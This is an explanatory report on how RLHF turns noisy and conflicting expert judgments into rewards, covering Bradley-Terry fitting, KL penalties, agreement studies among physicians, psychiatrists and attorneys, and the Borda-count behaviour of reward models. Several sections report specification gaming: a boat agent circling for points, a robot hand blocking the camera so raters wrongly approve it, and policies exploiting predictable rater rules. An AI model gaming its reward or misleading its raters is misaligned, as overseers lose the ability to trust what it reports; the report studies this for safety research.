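# Specification gaming under noisy and conflicting human feedback in human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning

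## The feedback loop and what it means to game it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of what it produces. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's behaviour to increase a number called the reward. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Nobody knows how to write a formula that scores answers to medical questions, but a doctor who reads two answers can usually say which is better, and RLHF builds a reward from many such choices. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

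Before this approach was used on chatbots, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. They showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which clip they preferred. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, compares this with a reward formula that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand, which produced a much less elegant flip.

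### One round of the loop

Suppose a 58-year-old woman tells a language model in training that her blood pressure at home averages 138 over 86, and asks whether she needs tablets. The model is the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. It writes two answers. Answer A suggests three months of exercise and less salt, then new readings. Answer B suggests seeing a doctor soon about medication. A physician reads both and picks B.

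A *rater* is anyone whose judgment serves as feedback, and an *expert* is a rater with training in the domain, like this physician. One pick records only that B beat A, and Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the winner may be just the less incorrect of two bad answers.

Developers therefore collect thousands of picks on thousands of questions and fit a *reward model* to them. This is usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single score for the answer. They then train the policy against the reward model. The policy writes answers to new questions, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. No physician reads these answers. Developers use the method because it reduces the human feedback they need, by roughly a factor of a thousand according to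 Christiano and colleagues, but it also means that most of the training happens without expert oversight.

Finally, the updated policy writes new pairs of answers, which go back to the experts, and another round begins. Skipping this step can ruin the result. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The comparisons were correct, since a program generated them from the true game score. But they covered only an untrained agent's play, and the reward model had captured only part of what mattered in later play.

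OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early language model of this kind, used about 33,000 questions for the reward model and 31,000 for the policy, according to Lambert. Training in 2026 involves many more rounds and adds other methods, such as rewards for answers that a program can check. Expert feedback has also grown. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, the trade outlet HTN reported that more than 260 physicians in 60 countries had worked with the company and had given feedback on model outputs more than 600,000 times.

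### From picks to scores

To get from picks to scores, most developers use the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives the chance that a rater prefers answer B to answer A on question x:

P(B beats A) = σ( r(x, B) − r(x, A) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(x, B) is the reward model's score for answer B to question x, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. If B scores 1.1 points more than A, its chance of winning is about 75%, and a gap of 3 points raises that to about 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting who wins from the difference between two players' points.

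Comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, because adding ten points to every answer's score would not change any prediction about which answer raters prefer. A score of 7 means only that raters would probably prefer that answer to one that scores 5, and both answers could still be bad.

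Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded picks as unsurprising as possible. The measure of surprise is the *logistic loss*, which for one pick is

loss = log( 1 + exp( −( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ) )

with y⁺ for the answer the rater chose and y⁻ for the one the rater turned down. Training adds this up over all picks and adjusts the reward model to make the total small. Say the model scores B 1.1 points above A. A physician who picks B then adds about 0.29 to the loss, and one who picks A adds about 1.39. If 75 physicians out of 100 pick B, the total for this pair is lowest when the gap is the natural logarithm of 3, which is 1.1, because at that point the predicted share equals the real one. A wider gap would make each of the 25 dissenters too expensive.

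### Raising the score without straying too far

With scores in hand, the obvious next move is to train the policy for the highest reward it can get. Developers do not quite do this. The reward model has learned from a limited set of answers, and a policy that strays far from them can, as Liu and colleagues put it, exploit the reward model's weaknesses without getting any better. In bad cases the policy ends up repeating itself, switching languages or filling its answers with odd characters. So the usual objective subtracts a penalty for distance from the starting point:

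maximise: expected reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

The symbol π stands for the policy in training, and π_base for the *base policy*, the model as it was before this training. Expected reward is the average of r(x, y) over the questions x in the training set and the answers y that π writes to them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. For a given question it is

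KL(π ‖ π_base) = Σ π(y|x) × log( π(y|x) / π_base(y|x) )

where the sum runs over all possible answers y, and π(y|x) is the probability that π gives to answer y on question x. In words: take an answer the new policy writes, ask how many times more probable it is now than it was under the base policy, take the logarithm, and average over everything the new policy writes. The result is zero if nothing has changed. It gets large when the new policy often writes things that the base policy almost never would have. Of the many restraints that researchers have tried, this penalty was still the most popular in 2026, according to Lambert.

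The parameter β is the *optimisation pressure*. A larger β shrinks the penalty and pushes the policy harder towards high-reward answers. The rest of this report follows the convention in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), which divides the penalty by β. Lambert's textbook and many papers multiply the penalty by β instead, so a large β there means a small update.

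The objective has an exact solution, at least for an idealised policy that can take on any probabilities at all:

π_new(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × exp( β × r(x, y) ) / Z(x)

Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(β × reward). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives a short proof in an appendix. Multiplying the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and the quantity to minimise for each question is then KL(π ‖ π_new) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so only the KL divergence matters. It is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π_new.

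For the blood pressure question, suppose the base policy writes only A or B, with equal probability, and B scores 1.1 points more because three in four physicians preferred it. With β at 1, the trained policy writes B 75% of the time, which happens to match the share of physicians who preferred it. With β at 3 it writes B 96% of the time, and with β at 5 more than 99%. At these higher values, patients would almost never see A, including the patients of the quarter of physicians who would have chosen it.

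### Two loopholes

The training maximises a score that stands in for what the designers want. *Specification gaming* is scoring well on the stated or learned objective without doing what the designers intended. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) traces it to the mistake of treating the reward as the definition of good behaviour in every possible situation, when it is only flawed evidence of what the designer wants.

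The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a video game in which the player races other boats around a course and earns points by hitting targets along the way. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the points, on the assumption that they would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to meet them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

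The fault here was in a rule someone had written, so the natural remedy was to ask people instead of writing rules. OpenAI proposed this at the time, among other ideas, and thought a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from circling. That seems right, since anyone watching would have seen that the boat was not racing.

Six months later, the same laboratory, OpenAI, had a case in which watching the agent did not help. Human raters judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to block the camera's view of the object, which made it look as if it had a grip when it did not. The raters approved these attempts, and their approval was the reward. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

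The boat exploited a loophole in the scoring rule, while the hand exploited one in the raters' judgment. A better reward model would not have fixed the hand's behaviour, because a model that predicted the raters' choices perfectly would have given the trick a perfect score. More choices from the same raters with the same view would have made things worse by confirming that the trick worked. Changing what the raters could see helped. The Pong agent's labels were correct, but its reward model had learned too little from them, so the remedy there is fresh comparisons. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) covers both problems, inaccurate human feedback and a reward model that generalises poorly from it. Krakovna and colleagues also expect specification gaming to grow as training algorithms improve, since a strong algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weak one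 would miss.

Language models have also learned to mislead the people who judge them. White lines added to a camera view can help raters see what a robot is doing, but raters of a medical answer have no similar visual aid and must rely on their own knowledge and the time they have to read.

### Three reasons why picks conflict

The physicians' votes may have split 75 to 25 for at least three reasons, and each needs to be handled differently.

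*Random error* is a mistake that does not depend on anything the policy can detect or control, as when a physician means to pick B but clicks on A. In their reward model, Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. Half of those random answers are right by chance, so the model never predicts more than 95% agreement, and a stray click on an easy pair has little effect on the scores.

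*Systematic error* is correlated with some property of the question, the response or the rater. For example, a physician picks the longer answer because it looks more thorough, although the extra paragraphs add nothing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this bias towards length among the common faults of preference data, along with a bias towards fluent but wrong answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how changes in a rater's state during the work could also distort the labels in a consistent way and carry over into the trained model. The misjudged depth in the grasping videos was a systematic error, and the policy learned to cause it reliably.

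*Genuine disagreement* occurs when careful, consistent raters apply different standards. One physician gives most weight to preventing a stroke and picks B, while another picks A to spare a patient with borderline readings years of tablets. Neither has made a mistake, and researchers have measured how often experts disagree in this way. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work that traces such conflicts to ambiguous wording, differences of interpretation and differing values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) explains that the standard pipeline doesn't account for these conflicts, because it assumes that combining raters' conflicting answers recovers the true signal. In the physicians' case, it is unclear what that signal would be.

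In principle, one can tell the three apart by asking again. A physician who misclicked will usually pick the other answer the second time. One who favours longer answers will make the same pick, but may change it when both answers are cut to the same length. The two who disagree about tablets will still disagree in both cases. In practice, few datasets contain repeated questions, and researchers draw these distinctions to suit their methods. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), for instance, separates annotation error from valid disagreement, but the disagreement it sets out to model is between annotators who rank the answers in the same order and differ on how good or bad they are, so its definition excludes two physicians who rank A and B in opposite orders.

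The logistic loss treats a vote for A the same whether it came from a slip, a bias toward long answers or a considered view about tablets. Discounting dissenting votes as noise isn't safe either, because a policy then loses little reward by writing answers that a knowledgeable minority would object to. But if training treats every vote as correct, a policy gains reward by triggering whatever errors the raters share. How can a system tolerate random error, systematic error and genuine disagreement without rewarding the policy for exploiting them?

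## How much domain experts disagree, and in what pattern

A developer who wants to treat random error, systematic error and genuine disagreement differently has to know how much of each the experts produce. Counting how often two experts match is a poor guide, because two physicians who give almost every answer a 4 out of 5 will match nearly all the time while providing little information about which answers are better. Researchers therefore compare how much ratings of the same answer differ with how much ratings differ overall.

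### Measuring agreement

The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) makes this comparison with variances:

ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_raters + V_rest)

V_answers is the variance that comes from raters agreeing that some answers are better than others. V_raters comes from some raters being stricter than others overall, and V_rest is everything else. An ICC of 1 means that a rating depends only on the answer, not on the rater. This formula is for a single rater's scores. The version for the average of k raters divides V_raters and V_rest by k, so an averaged score always looks more reliable than one person's.

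Suppose one psychiatrist rates three answers 4, 4 and 5, and another rates them 2, 2 and 3. They agree on which answer is best, but their scores are always two points apart. V_answers is 1/3, V_raters is 2 and V_rest is 0, so the ICC is 0.14 for a single rater and 0.25 for the average of the two.

*Krippendorff's alpha* compares two amounts of disagreement:

α = 1 − D_observed / D_expected

On a numerical scale, D_observed is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same answer, and D_expected is the same average for any two ratings in the whole set. For the two psychiatrists these are 4 and 2.93, so alpha is −0.36. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement. At 0, two ratings of the same answer differ as much as two ratings picked at random, and below 0 they differ more. The two psychiatrists ranked the answers identically, so a negative alpha need not mean that raters ranked them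 in opposite orders, as people often assume. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) gives a real example, in which language models and human experts rated 1,600 summaries. The rank correlation between them hardly varied across criteria, while alpha changed sign.

Both coefficients also drop when ratings vary little. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), raters of student work were unanimous on 93% of the responses for one criterion, but the low variation kept alpha at only 0.15.

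A coefficient shows how much raters disagree but not where the disagreement comes from. To describe its sources, many researchers use terms from *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), a book about professionals who judge the same case differently. Suppose two psychiatrists each rate one answer about self-harm and one about ADHD. If the first gives 4 and 5 and the second gives 2 and 3, the second is stricter, and the gap is *level noise*. If the first gives 4 and 2 and the second gives 2 and 4, they are equally strict on average but react differently to each answer, which is *pattern noise*. If one of them gives the same answer a 4 on Monday and a 3 on Friday, that is *occasion noise*.

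The distinction matters for RLHF because level noise disappears when experts compare answers instead of scoring them. A psychiatrist who takes two points off every answer still picks the same winner from each pair. Pattern noise and occasion noise remain, because they can change which answer an expert prefers.

Occasion noise can be large in medicine. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 studies, including a survey that gave surgeons 19 test cases. More than 90% of the surgeons agreed on only five. When they judged the cases again later, at least a fifth of the opinions had changed in 12 of the 19.

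### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how well experts agree on answers to people with mental health problems. They wrote prompts that varied in severity and in how openly the person described the problem. In one version a man mentions that his after-work routine has become more elaborate, and in another he says outright that he is drinking far more than he used to. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts, giving 360 responses.

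Three certified psychiatrists rated every response on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model had written it. They had first spent 90 minutes going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing where they differed. The intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) for a single rater still ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. By a common guideline, anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the highest ICC to 0.556.

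Two of the eight scales concern harm, and the paper is inconsistent about which way they run: its rubric gives a 5 to a harmless response, while its results treat a high score as more harm. These are the figures that Jafari and colleagues report for the other six:

| Scale | ICC (one rater) | Alpha | Mean, rater A | Mean, rater B | Mean, rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
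| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The raters agreed least on boundaries, meaning how clearly a response states the limits of what an AI can do and when the person needs professional help. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while Rater A's scores for the same responses ranged from 3 to 5. Of the 170 responses that A gave a 4, C gave 163 (96%) a 2.

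The disagreement on boundaries looks mostly like level noise, meaning a wide, nearly constant gap between C and the other two psychiatrists. Jafari and colleagues take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, but their numbers fit the simpler explanation of level noise. C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses, so the 96% mostly repeats that fact, and a 4 from A is almost no evidence of what C thought of that particular response. The ICC is also slightly above zero, which it could not be if the psychiatrists had tended to rank the responses in opposite orders.

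Disagreement also varied by topic. Jafari and colleagues measured the average distance between each rating and the mean of the three psychiatrists' ratings. It was 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm, and 0.461 for ADHD. Seven of the ten most disputed responses concerned suicide or self-harm, although those topics made up only a fifth of the set. But the psychiatrists also disagreed a good deal about ADHD, and the average distance was only about 30% larger for suicide.

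### What the psychiatrists said

To check whether the disagreement came from careless rating, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes after the ratings were complete. The three had different ideas of what a good response is. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and mostly passed those that could not. B worried about responses that are safe but so cold that the person closes the chat and never tries again. C cared most about cultural context and how little an AI can know about the person it is talking to, so C gave high marks on boundaries only when the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. On boundaries, A required only that the response suggest seeing a professional and not pretend to be therapy.

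Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold incompatible clinical philosophies, and that more calibration would produce conformity instead of agreement. For boundaries this is partly convincing, because C applied a clear standard to nearly every response. But the rubric may also have contributed to the disagreement. It reserves a 4 for a response with "Clear role statement; recommends professional care when warranted", and a response that recommends a doctor without mentioning that it is an AI meets only half of that description. A gave credit for the recommendation, while C penalised the missing disclaimer. If the researchers had asked about the role statement and the recommendation separately, A and C might have agreed on what each response contained and differed only on how much a missing disclaimer matters. That would still be a real disagreement, but a much narrower one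 than a coefficient of −0.203 suggests.

There are other reasons for caution. The researchers picked psychiatrists with different specialties and orientations, so three colleagues from one clinic might have agreed more. People who explain their ratings afterwards may make them sound more principled than they were. Since nobody rated the same response twice, the study could not measure how much of the disagreement was occasion noise. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels.

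### 186 physicians and 29,511 cases

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes a much larger set of judgments, drawn from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations for testing language models. Each case in the part it uses consists of a conversation, a model's response and one of 34 criteria, and physicians judge whether the response meets the criterion. In total, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

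Borgohain and Mariathas coded physicians' yes and no labels as 1 and 0 and split the variance by source. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4%, differences between criteria for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. This suggests that physicians are about equally strict. Seven physicians stood out, and removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

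The 81.8% includes more than disagreement between physicians, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the case itself. If all physicians agree that one response is good and another is bad, that difference is still counted in the 81.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas equate the figure with pattern and occasion noise, which comes close to treating it all as disagreement. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much physicians agree. Physicians passed 77% of responses, so two verdicts drawn at random would differ 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), but two physicians on the same case differed only about 22% of the time. That makes alpha about 0.38, so close to two fifths of the variance is shared between physicians. The criteria account for some of this shared variance, and the rest, roughly a quarter of the 81.8%, comes from differences between responses that both physicians saw.

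What predicts a dispute? Mostly nothing that they tried:

- No two medical specialties differed reliably, out of 300 pairs.
- Criteria with more value-laden wording drew more disagreement, but wording and length together explained about 1% of it.
- A classifier that used surface features such as word counts scored 0.58 on a measure called AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen disputed case as likelier to be disputed than an undisputed one. A coin toss scores 0.5.
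- Classifiers that used text embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, scored 0.485, no better than the coin.

Disagreement did vary with the kind of uncertainty in the prompt, which physicians had already classified for some HealthBench prompts in a separate group decision. When the prompt left out information or was ambiguously phrased, physicians split on 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% for prompts with no uncertainty (odds ratio 2.55). When the prompt had the necessary information but medicine has no settled answer, they split on 13.4%, about the same as for prompts with no uncertainty.

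Physicians disagreed least on criteria about hedging (19.2%) and most on criteria about asking for more context (30.0%). The low rate for hedging is surprising, because one would expect doctors to disagree most where medicine is unsettled. A plausible explanation is that physicians can agree that a question is open, and therefore that a good response should say so. Missing information may not itself cause the higher disagreement about context, because prompts that lack information may come with criteria that are harder to judge. Missing information also explains only about 3% of the variance in whether physicians split, so most disputes have some other cause that nobody has identified.

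The 58-year-old with readings of 138 over 86 did not say whether she has diabetes or has ever had a stroke. A physician who pictures a healthy woman might well pick the answer about exercise and salt, while one who pictures a patient with other risks would pick the one about medication. One more sentence from the patient could lead them to the same answer, even though they seem to apply different standards. A psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues described the same difficulty: "I might imagine a different person than you do."

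### Does disagreement lie with the person or the case?

Jafari and colleagues attribute disagreement to differences between individuals, while Borgohain and Mariathas find that the individual has almost no effect. The studies differ in several aspects of their design that could explain the conflicting results.

The number of points on a rating scale explains little of the disagreement between raters. Yes/no judgments can hide or exaggerate a gap between a strict rater and a lenient one, depending on where the line falls. With a pass mark of 3 on the five-point boundaries scale, A would have passed nearly everything and C would have failed 92%. Graded scales can also produce high agreement. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ICC of 0.88 for clinicians who scored the work of medical AI agents from 1 to 7.

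The size of the panel explains more. C is one of three raters in the psychiatry panel but would be one of 186 in HealthBench's. With three raters, one person with an unusual standard can dominate the results, and three people are far too few to estimate how much psychiatrists in general differ. HealthBench is better for estimating how much physicians differ, with more than 300 judgments per physician, but 94% of its cases have exactly two raters. When those two disagree, there is no majority and no way to know whether a third physician would have found one of the verdicts odd.

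The person effect averages each physician's strictness over all criteria. A HealthBench physician who is strict on one criterion and lenient on another will therefore look average, and the 2.4% will miss the difference. Rater C's strictness was similarly uneven. C was strict about boundaries and empathy, but C's mean on correctness was 3.79, almost the same as B's 3.78. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried a model that allows each physician to apply each criterion in their own way. The physician-by-criterion term accounted for half of the variance otherwise attributed to criteria, or about 8% of the total, more than three times what the physicians' overall strictness explains. They mention this result only among the limitations, but it is the HealthBench figure closest to what Jafari and colleagues describe.

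The psychiatrists often disagreed about particular cases. Their mean ratings for active listening were within 0.4 points of one another, but the ICC was only 0.295, so most of the disagreement on that scale must be about individual responses rather than overall strictness.

The two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. In both, experts disagree mainly about particular responses, but some also hold a firm standard of their own on some criteria. These personal standards can outweigh every other source of disagreement when the panel is small and the criterion bundles several things together. Neither study shows how often an expert would repeat the same verdict. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who looked again at a borderline breast biopsy repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians are similarly inconsistent when judging chatbots,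 much of what looks like case-by-case disagreement is occasion noise.

### Where experts agree, and how lawyers compare

Expert agreement is not always poor. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), five senior specialists used nine five-point scales to score reports on 60 patients, some written by physicians and some by 16 language models. The ICCs for the average of the five specialists' scores ranged from 0.748 to 0.940. The equivalent for one specialist is about 0.37 to 0.76, which is still well above any of the psychiatrists' figures.

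Part of the reason is that the reports differed so much in quality. One of the weaker models gave 42 of 60 patients the same diagnosis, a flaw that specialists could easily agree on. When Xie and colleagues looked only at the reports by physicians, which were presumably closer in quality, agreement fell on every scale. On the scales with the least agreement, it was about 0.27 for a single specialist, which is within the psychiatrists' range. This matters for RLHF because the two answers in a pair usually come from the same model and may be about equally good. As the model improves and stops making obvious mistakes, experts may well agree less.

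Agreement also depends on what raters have to judge. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which covers emotional support from AI, a subject close to the psychiatrists', two experts judged how far responses soothed the user, reframed the problem or endorsed what the user had said. Their agreement was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), scores from people who graded financial models with a detailed rubric correlated at 0.986. The few disputes were mostly about whether someone else could check and maintain the spreadsheet, and rarely about whether a number was right.

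Agreement among legal experts falls somewhere in between. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts assessed whether documents complied with the EU's AI Act, and alpha was 0.651. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest parallel to RLHF because its 51 attorneys compared pairs of answers. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 do 30 legal tasks and varied its instructions to produce three levels of quality. An attorney's choice between two levels matched the majority of the other attorneys 66.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Attorneys generally saw different versions of the work, so some of the mismatch is probably due to differences between the texts rather than between the attorneys.

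The attorneys also scored work against checklists that legal experts had written for each task. The better version got the higher score only 54% of the time, compared with 67% for direct comparisons, and scoring took more than twice as long. These results seem to favour direct comparisons, but the better versions were also longer. Yang and colleagues had attorneys judge 300 more pairs in which the weaker version was longer, and estimated that about two thirds of the attorneys' preference for the better work was associated with length. Good legal work may need to be long, so this doesn't prove bias, but it shows that experts can agree with one another for a reason that has little to do with the law.

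### Noise or information?

Researchers draw opposite lessons from such findings. Kahneman and his co-authors treat variation between professionals who judge the same case as a fault. In Sibony and Sunstein's summary of *Noise*, the average sentence in one study of judges was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by 3.5 years. In their view, a defendant's punishment should not depend on which judge hears the case. Dlugos and colleagues similarly argue that two men with the same chest pain should not be treated differently, with one given an angiogram and the other only reassurance.

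Jafari and colleagues, by contrast, regard the psychiatrists' disagreement as "contested signal", and draw on research holding that forcing raters into one answer discards knowledge about the question. Researchers in this camp defend the stable part of pattern noise, but none of them defends occasion noise. The two sides are closer on the facts than their vocabulary suggests, because Sibony and Sunstein also say that pattern noise "reflects the values, preferences, and tastes of individuals", though they think those tastes should not determine what a court or a hospital decides.

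How to interpret disagreement depends on whether the case has an answer that all the experts are trying to find. A biopsy has a correct diagnosis, so a pathologist who disagrees with the others is probably wrong. There may be no such answer to how many disclaimers a lonely person needs from a chatbot. The HealthBench result on missing information suggests another possibility, that physicians disagree because they fill a gap in the question differently. This fits neither case well, because those physicians have made no mistake and may share all their values.

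The argument about fairness also changes with a trained model. Every user gets the same policy, so no one's result depends on which judge is on duty. Chance now enters during training, where the policy depends on which experts the developer happened to hire and what the reward model learns from their conflicting labels.

For specification gaming, the pattern of disagreement probably matters more than the amount. This is an inference, as neither Jafari and colleagues nor Borgohain and Mariathas trained a policy on their data. A policy can exploit only disagreement it can predict from the question and its own answer. If a psychiatrist marks a response down because they are tired, no change in wording would prevent it, and the policy learns nothing from it. A policy also can't exploit rater A's leniency itself, because it can't predict whether A or C will rate the response. But C's rule about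 disclaimers and the attorneys' preference for longer work are both easy to learn. One sentence reminding the user that this is an AI would probably have raised the score on boundaries regardless of the rest of the response, and A would probably not have objected.

By the same reasoning, disagreements that no classifier can predict, like most of those in HealthBench, should be hard to exploit. This is only mildly reassuring, because a policy only has to find wordings that get approved, and it can try a great many during training. Borgohain and Mariathas tested something different, whether a classifier could predict that two physicians would disagree.

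## What a single reward model makes of conflicting judgments

When two psychiatrists pick different winners from the same pair of answers, the training data usually records both picks but not who made them or why. The reward model must still give each answer one score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information *hidden context*: anything that affects a rater's judgment but is not part of the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity, the patient a physician imagines when a question leaves out the medical history, and a passing lapse of attention. Hidden context therefore covers random error, systematic error and genuine disagreement.

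It also arises when a developer merges comparisons that raters made under different instructions. In a dataset from Anthropic, raters judged half of the answer pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They tested all three on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of the prompts, the model trained on helpfulness for 52.4%, and the combined model for 25.1%. The combined model's input didn't show which standard a rater had applied, so its result fell between the other two. Training on harmlessness alone doesn't solve this, because that model judged helpfulness no better than chance.

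### Fitting scores amounts to a vote

How does the fit settle a conflict? The mathematics is simplest under ideal conditions, with unlimited comparisons of answers to one question and a reward model that can give each answer any score at all. Suppose the answers that raters compare come from a distribution D. The *Borda score* of an answer y is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn candidate:

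Borda(y) = average over z of P(y beats z)

Here z is a candidate drawn from D, and P(y beats z) is the share of raters who prefer y to z. An answer compared with itself counts as a tie, or one half. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent rule for elections in the 18th century. Each voter gives no points to the candidate they rank last, one point to the next, and so on, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

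Under these conditions, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers exactly by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. The average logistic loss is

L(r) = − average over y and z of P(y beats z) × log σ( r(y) − r(z) )

Raising the score of y a little lowers the loss on comparisons that y wins and raises it on those that y loses. The net effect is the derivative

∂L/∂r(y) = D(y) × average over z of [ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) − P(y beats z) ]

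where D(y) is the chance of drawing y. At the minimum this derivative is zero, so

average over z of σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = Borda(y)

The left side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for y, and the right side is y's actual average win rate. For a given set of fitted scores, the left side always increases with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward, and vice versa.

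The proof doesn't assume that raters behave as the Bradley–Terry model describes, which makes it useful when experts disagree. Halpern and colleagues trace the last equation to a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, but they all assumed that the model was correct. Lowell Bruce Anderson and co-authors stated the theorem in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF and hidden context. As An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, developers have therefore been using a voting rule without meaning to choose one.

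### One hundred experts and three replies

Suppose a lonely person writes to a chatbot, and 100 psychiatrists compare three possible replies. Reply A is warm and has no disclaimer. Reply B is just as warm and adds one sentence saying it comes from an AI. Reply C puts a long disclaimer before a few words of comfort. Fifty-five psychiatrists find disclaimers off-putting and rank A over B over C. The other 45 think a disclaimer is essential and rank B over C over A.

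| Reply | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Average against the other two | Fitted reward (A set to 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

A wins both of its head-to-head votes, which makes it a *Condorcet winner*, but the fitted model gives B the highest reward. The model predicts that 63% of the psychiatrists prefer B to A, when only 45% do, and that 82% prefer B to C, when all of them do. Because the model gives each reply a single score, it can reflect B's unanimous win over C only by raising B's score, which also raises the predicted preference for B over A.

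*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a smaller example of the same effect. Three of five people rank blue as their favourite colour, but red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6, because those three all rank red second and the other two rank blue last.

If the psychiatrists never see C, the only data left is the 55 to 45 vote between A and B, and A scores 0.20 above B, even though none of the psychiatrists has changed their mind about either.

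### The policy supplies the candidates

B's Borda score exceeds A's by 0.5c − 0.05, where c is C's share of the candidates. B therefore gets the higher reward whenever C makes up more than 10% of the candidates, regardless of how the rest are split between A and B.

In RLHF the candidates come from the policy. Suppose the base policy writes the three replies equally often, so that the first reward model favours B. Training with β at 3 gives a policy that writes B 82% of the time, A 17% and C just under 1%. If the developer fits a new reward model to pairs from this policy, C is far below the 10% mark, so A gets a higher reward than B. The second round reverses the first, although the experts and their opinions are the same. Keeping the old comparisons would soften the reversal, but the winner would then depend on how many of them the developer keeps.

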